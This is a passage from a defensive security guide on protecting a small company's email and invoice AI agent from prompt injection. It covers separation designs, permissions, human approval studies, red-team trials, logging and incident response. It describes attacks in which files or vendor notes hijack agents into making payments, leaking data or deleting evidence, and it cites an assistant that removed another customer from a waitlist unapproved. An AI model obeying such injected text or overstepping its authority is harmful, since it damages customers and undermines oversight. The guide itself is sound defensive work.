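Separation works best when the user's request already determines the steps. Costa and colleagues found that the planner had to see the content of the data before choosing its next action in only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, compared with 43.8% of its banking tasks. In many of those banking tasks, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, so the policies correctly block them.

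Both successful attacks on Randori were on a task of this kind. The user asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The task required an option in Randori that lets a plan declare untrusted data trusted. When the researchers removed that option, the attack failed, but the agent also couldn't complete the task when there was no attack. They note that three other systems had trouble with similar cases, which suggests a limit of the approach rather than a flaw in one design.

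With CaMeL's policies off, its planner was asked to follow a file's instructions precisely. It wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool the instruction named. This let the file control the agent's actions, which separation is supposed to prevent, and two attacks succeeded.

Marlow can avoid such requests by deciding in advance what customers may request by email. They might request a manual, an order's status or a repair visit, each with its own short plan. The reader picks one of the three or "other", and a person handles everything under "other". No email can add a task to the list, though customers with unusual requests wait longer.

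### Recommended permissions for Marlow

Marlow doesn't need CaMeL or FIDES for its three jobs because the steps are the same every time. Its staff can write each plan once as ordinary software and use a model only to read. The main work is setting the permissions.

| Job | What the agent can read | What the agent can do | Limits in the framework | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting the inbox | One message at a time, public product information and the verified sender's own records | Choose a category or a standard reply; save a draft | No sending, deleting or changing settings; no web access; no outside images or links in drafts | A wrong label hides an urgent message; an employee sends a false draft; a thief in a customer's mailbox gets that customer's data |
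| Paying invoices | One invoice, its order and delivery record, and the supplier's row in the vendor master file | Extract the invoice's details; draft a payment | Account number only from the vendor master file; amount no higher than the order; no access to approvals, payments or supplier details | An employee has already put a thief's account in the vendor master file; the agent matches an invoice to the wrong order |
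| Counting tickets | One ticket at a time, with no connection to the customer database | Choose a category from the list | A script writes the category; only approved formulas; the report goes only to a fixed list of managers | Fake or misleading tickets distort the totals |

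## Human approval, testing and response to an incident

Marlow's agent can't send a drafted reply or release a payment, so an employee does both. This check protects the company only if the employee notices when something is wrong, and studies from 2026 found that people often don't. Marlow should therefore ask for approval sparingly, test the whole setup before launch and plan how to respond if an attack succeeds.

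### Which actions should wait for a person

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It advises companies to classify an agent's actions by their likely impact and how easy they are to reverse, and to require a person to approve those with a high impact. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, because an attacker could persuade an agent that no approval was necessary.

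An action can be minor for the user and still harm someone else. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

| Action at Marlow | Rule | What the approver must see |
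|---|---|---|
| Label an email, pick a standard reply, sort a ticket | No approval | Nothing at the time; an employee checks a sample later |
| Send a drafted reply | Approval | The full address, whether Marlow has written to it before, the whole text, and every attachment and link |
| Pay an invoice | Approval | The supplier, the full account number, the amount, and when the account last changed |
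| Add a formula that isn't on the approved list | Approval | The whole formula, including any web address or invisible characters |
| Change bank details, create a forwarding rule, delete mail or logs | Never | Nothing, because the agent has no tool for it |

The actions in the last row are rare enough for an employee to do them directly. Leaving the agent no way to request them removes the risk that someone will approve such a request carelessly.

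The agencies' advice is stricter than Marlow's plan. They say companies should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, would rule out an inbox of customer correspondence. They also recommend starting with little access and adding more as the agent proves reliable. Marlow could begin with the ticket count, then let the agent label mail, and leave invoices until last.

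### How often people approve a bad action

People who see many approval requests stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve, so the figure alone isn't proof of carelessness.

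To find out whether people check permission prompts before approving them, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

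The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also used the results to promote auto mode, its automated alternative to prompts, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding a tired reviewer to the automated check would have helped very little.

An automated check can't replace the person who approves Marlow's payments, because it can't tell from an email whether Calder Motors has really changed banks. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems. But a company's agent may stop asking for approval if the default settings change. In October 2026, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so Marlow should check this setting in any product it uses.

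*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested tasks closer to office work. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions involving email, travel and purchases. There was no attacker, but seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

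Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. This reduced approval prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

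Some participants may have wanted the extra actions, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. But the standing rules reliably protected people only where they had chosen "never". Marlow has to make those choices before launch, when nobody is rushing to finish a task.

Warnings help people notice a compromised agent only a little. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had already compromised, including a mail agent that leaked information in a reply and then deleted the evidence. When the only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6% of participants spotted anything unusual, compared with 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work. Before the test, about three quarters had felt confident that they could spot problems with AI. The study didn't measure whether people approved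 the agents' actions, but an employee who notices nothing unusual has no reason to refuse.

### What the approval prompt has to show

An agent's request for approval can look harmless when the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A hostile note from a vendor causes the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

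The researchers showed such requests to 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions using one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact file, recipient and other details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
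| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance, but the overall benefit of showing more evidence is large. Half the requests in the study were harmful, which probably kept the volunteers alert. An employee at Marlow might see one harmful request in several thousand and would probably do worse than the volunteers.

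The better prompt would add only about 1.4 hours a month to Marlow's approval work if each of its 300 monthly invoices took 33.2 seconds to approve instead of 16.3.

As with payments, the framework should fill in the approval prompt from the tool call, and the approval should cover only that exact action. The prompt should show the complete email address as well as the display name. It should also show the complete formula, which the original approval prompt in CellShock hid. Finally, it should show whether the action can be undone, which people want to know, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners.

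Software should automatically block any action that a fixed rule can identify as forbidden, so that people have fewer requests to review. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitoring software block actions by itself, the number of attacks that caused harm fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one agent and from 58 to 7 out of 120 with another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

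Marlow can test its approvers using Anthropic's method. Once a month, someone sets the payment software to reject a fake payment with a wrong account number, even if it is approved, and then adds the payment to the approval queue. If the approver accepts it, Marlow should reduce the number of requests or improve the prompt.

### A trial on a copy of the mailbox

Before launch, Marlow should attack its own agent somewhere it can do no harm.

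1. Copy the mailbox and spreadsheets, and replace real names, passwords and account numbers with invented ones. The copy should be as large as the original and look real, because some models behave differently when they appear to be in a test, as the agencies' guidance warns.
2. Connect the agent to test accounts with the same permissions it will have in use. Outgoing mail goes to a holding folder, and the test payment system moves no money.
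3. Plant dummy secrets, such as fake passwords and customer records. Each one should be unique, so that a leaked secret identifies the file it came from.
4. Send attacks through every route an outsider could use. These should include hidden text, a polite request from an impostor, a fake mailbox fault, an invoice with a changed account, a ticket containing instructions and a price list with a false exchange rate.
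5. Mix in ordinary work and count how much the agent completes.
6. Check the holding folder, the payment records and the network log for damage, and don't rely on the agent's summary. A request to an unapproved web address counts as a failure even if no secret is visible in it, because the agent may have encoded the secret.

Marlow needs to repeat the trial after every change to the model, the instructions or the tools. In Litvak's phishing tests, a warning that helped one model caused another to block two thirds of genuine mail. Some vendors change the model behind a product without any action by the customer. Marlow should therefore keep the product on one model version where the product allows it, and otherwise run a short trial every week.

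Chance could easily explain a small difference between trials, such as two of 300 attacks succeeding before an update and five of 300 after it. The weakness behind each successful attack is still worth fixing.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose Marlow makes 300 attack attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

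(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 attempts, *p* is about 1%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 200 hostile messages succeeds is

1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 87%

| Attempts with no success | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 200 messages at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 1% | 87% |
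| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |

The top AutomationBench entry in November cost $1.69 per run. At that rate, 300 attempts would cost about $500 and 3,000 about $5,000. A trial of 30 attempts can reveal an obvious weakness but is too small to justify letting an agent send payments.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but repeats of the same attack usually aren't. Anthropic's 720 failed injection attempts against Claude Code consisted of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If all 720 were independent, the highest plausible success rate would be about 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, they would count as only 72 attempts, and the limit would be about 4%. The actual limit is probably somewhere in between. Marlow should therefore test many different attacks rather than repeat a few many times.

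Even a test of 3,000 different attacks would understate the risk, because criminals can practice on a private copy of the agent. If one wording in 1,000 fools the agent every time, a random sample of wordings would show a success rate of 0.1%, but a criminal who had found that wording would succeed with every email. If an attack works in Marlow's trial, someone should therefore run it another ten or twenty times and try variations. The attacks in Anthropic's evaluation had been adapted to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than to the models it reported on.

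### Logs that trace an action to its cause

If a customer asks why Marlow sent them someone else's contract, an employee needs to find the message that caused it. That is possible only if the framework has given every run a number and recorded the following under it:

- the email, schedule or user request that started the run, with a copy of the original message;
- everything the agent read, and where each item came from;
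- every tool call with its complete inputs and result, including calls the framework refused;
- what each approval prompt displayed, who answered it, and when;
- the account used and the versions of the model, instructions and tools.

The employee looks up the contract email, finds the run that drafted it and reads what was in the agent's context. This might reveal a hostile message that arrived three days earlier. The employee then searches for every other run in which the agent read the same message or a summary of it, since those may have caused harm that nobody has reported yet.

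In interim guidance, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends keeping the agent's transcripts together with access and network logs from the systems around it, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Network logs matter because a leak can happen after the agent has finished, as when Teams fetched an image. The NCSC also advises making logs tamper-proof where possible. The framework should write them somewhere the agent can't reach, because a hijacked agent could otherwise erase the evidence.

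Complete logs are large and repetitive, and they contain private correspondence, so Marlow should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them. They also contain any hostile instructions the agent received, so if Marlow uses another agent to search the logs, that agent shouldn't have tools for sending or changing anything.

### Signs of an attack

The framework can raise an alert when the agent does something unusual for its job. At Marlow, these events would deserve a look:

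- a draft addressed to someone who has no connection with the email that started the run;
- a search for passwords or bank details during a task that doesn't need them;
- repeated attempts at something the framework has refused;
- a web address with a long string of unexplained characters;
- a new forwarding rule in the mailbox;
- a run that takes far more steps than usual, or starts at an unusual time;
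- a reported result with no matching record, such as a draft that doesn't exist.

Most alerts will have innocent causes, such as a complicated order, which can lead to a long agent run. The six agencies recommend giving priority to cases where a safeguard stopped the agent or a person refused its request. The list of these cases is short enough for someone at Marlow to read every day.

Marlow can also plant a fake record that no job needs, such as a spreadsheet of invented passwords, and set an alert for whenever anything opens it. The NCSC recommended such traps in November 2026 against attackers who use AI to break into systems from outside, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. A trap like this would also catch a hijacked agent that searches widely, but it would miss one that only changes a single account number.

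### What to do in the first hours

The NCSC says a company should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Its interim advice dates from August 20, 2026, and formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. In earlier guidance, the NCSC told companies to include agent failures, misuse and loss of control in their response plans, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Marlow's plan could have six steps.

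1. **Stop the agent.** Pressing stop in the chat window may not be enough, since a script in Copilot Cowork kept running after the user did so. Marlow should halt the framework, cancel scheduled runs, and cut the agent's connections to the network and the model. At least two employees should know how to do this from anywhere. Summer Yue couldn't stop an agent by phone and had to run to the computer.
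2. **Revoke its tokens.** Changing a password may leave existing tokens working, so an administrator should revoke the tokens and end open sessions as well. Some services accept a token until it expires even after that, which is another reason to use short-lived ones. Marlow should also replace any password the agent could have read, and disable the agent's account rather than delete it, because deleting it could destroy evidence.
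3. **Find what it sent or changed.** The logs should show emails, drafts, payments, edited cells and shared links. An employee should also look for forwarding rules and file-sharing links, since these can keep leaking data after the agent has stopped.
4. **Contact the bank.** If a payment may have gone to a thief, someone should call the bank and ask for a recall as soon as they find it, while others continue the search.
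5. **Notify those affected.** Customers need to know which of their data leaked, and suppliers need a warning if someone is impersonating them. The law may set a deadline. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
6. **Keep the hostile message as a test.** Marlow should save the original file, because forwarding an email can remove hidden text and sender information. It should then add the message and several variations to its trial.

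The agencies also advise companies to practice their response. Marlow could do this during a trial by planting a leak for an employee to discover and timing how long it takes to stop the agent, revoke its access and identify the email that caused the leak.

After a real incident, Marlow should restore damaged spreadsheets from a version saved before the hostile message arrived. It should then remove the permission that let the attack succeed and rerun the whole trial before restarting the agent. The NCSC suggests running agents only during office hours at first, when someone is available to intervene, and at night and on weekends only after the controls have proved effective.
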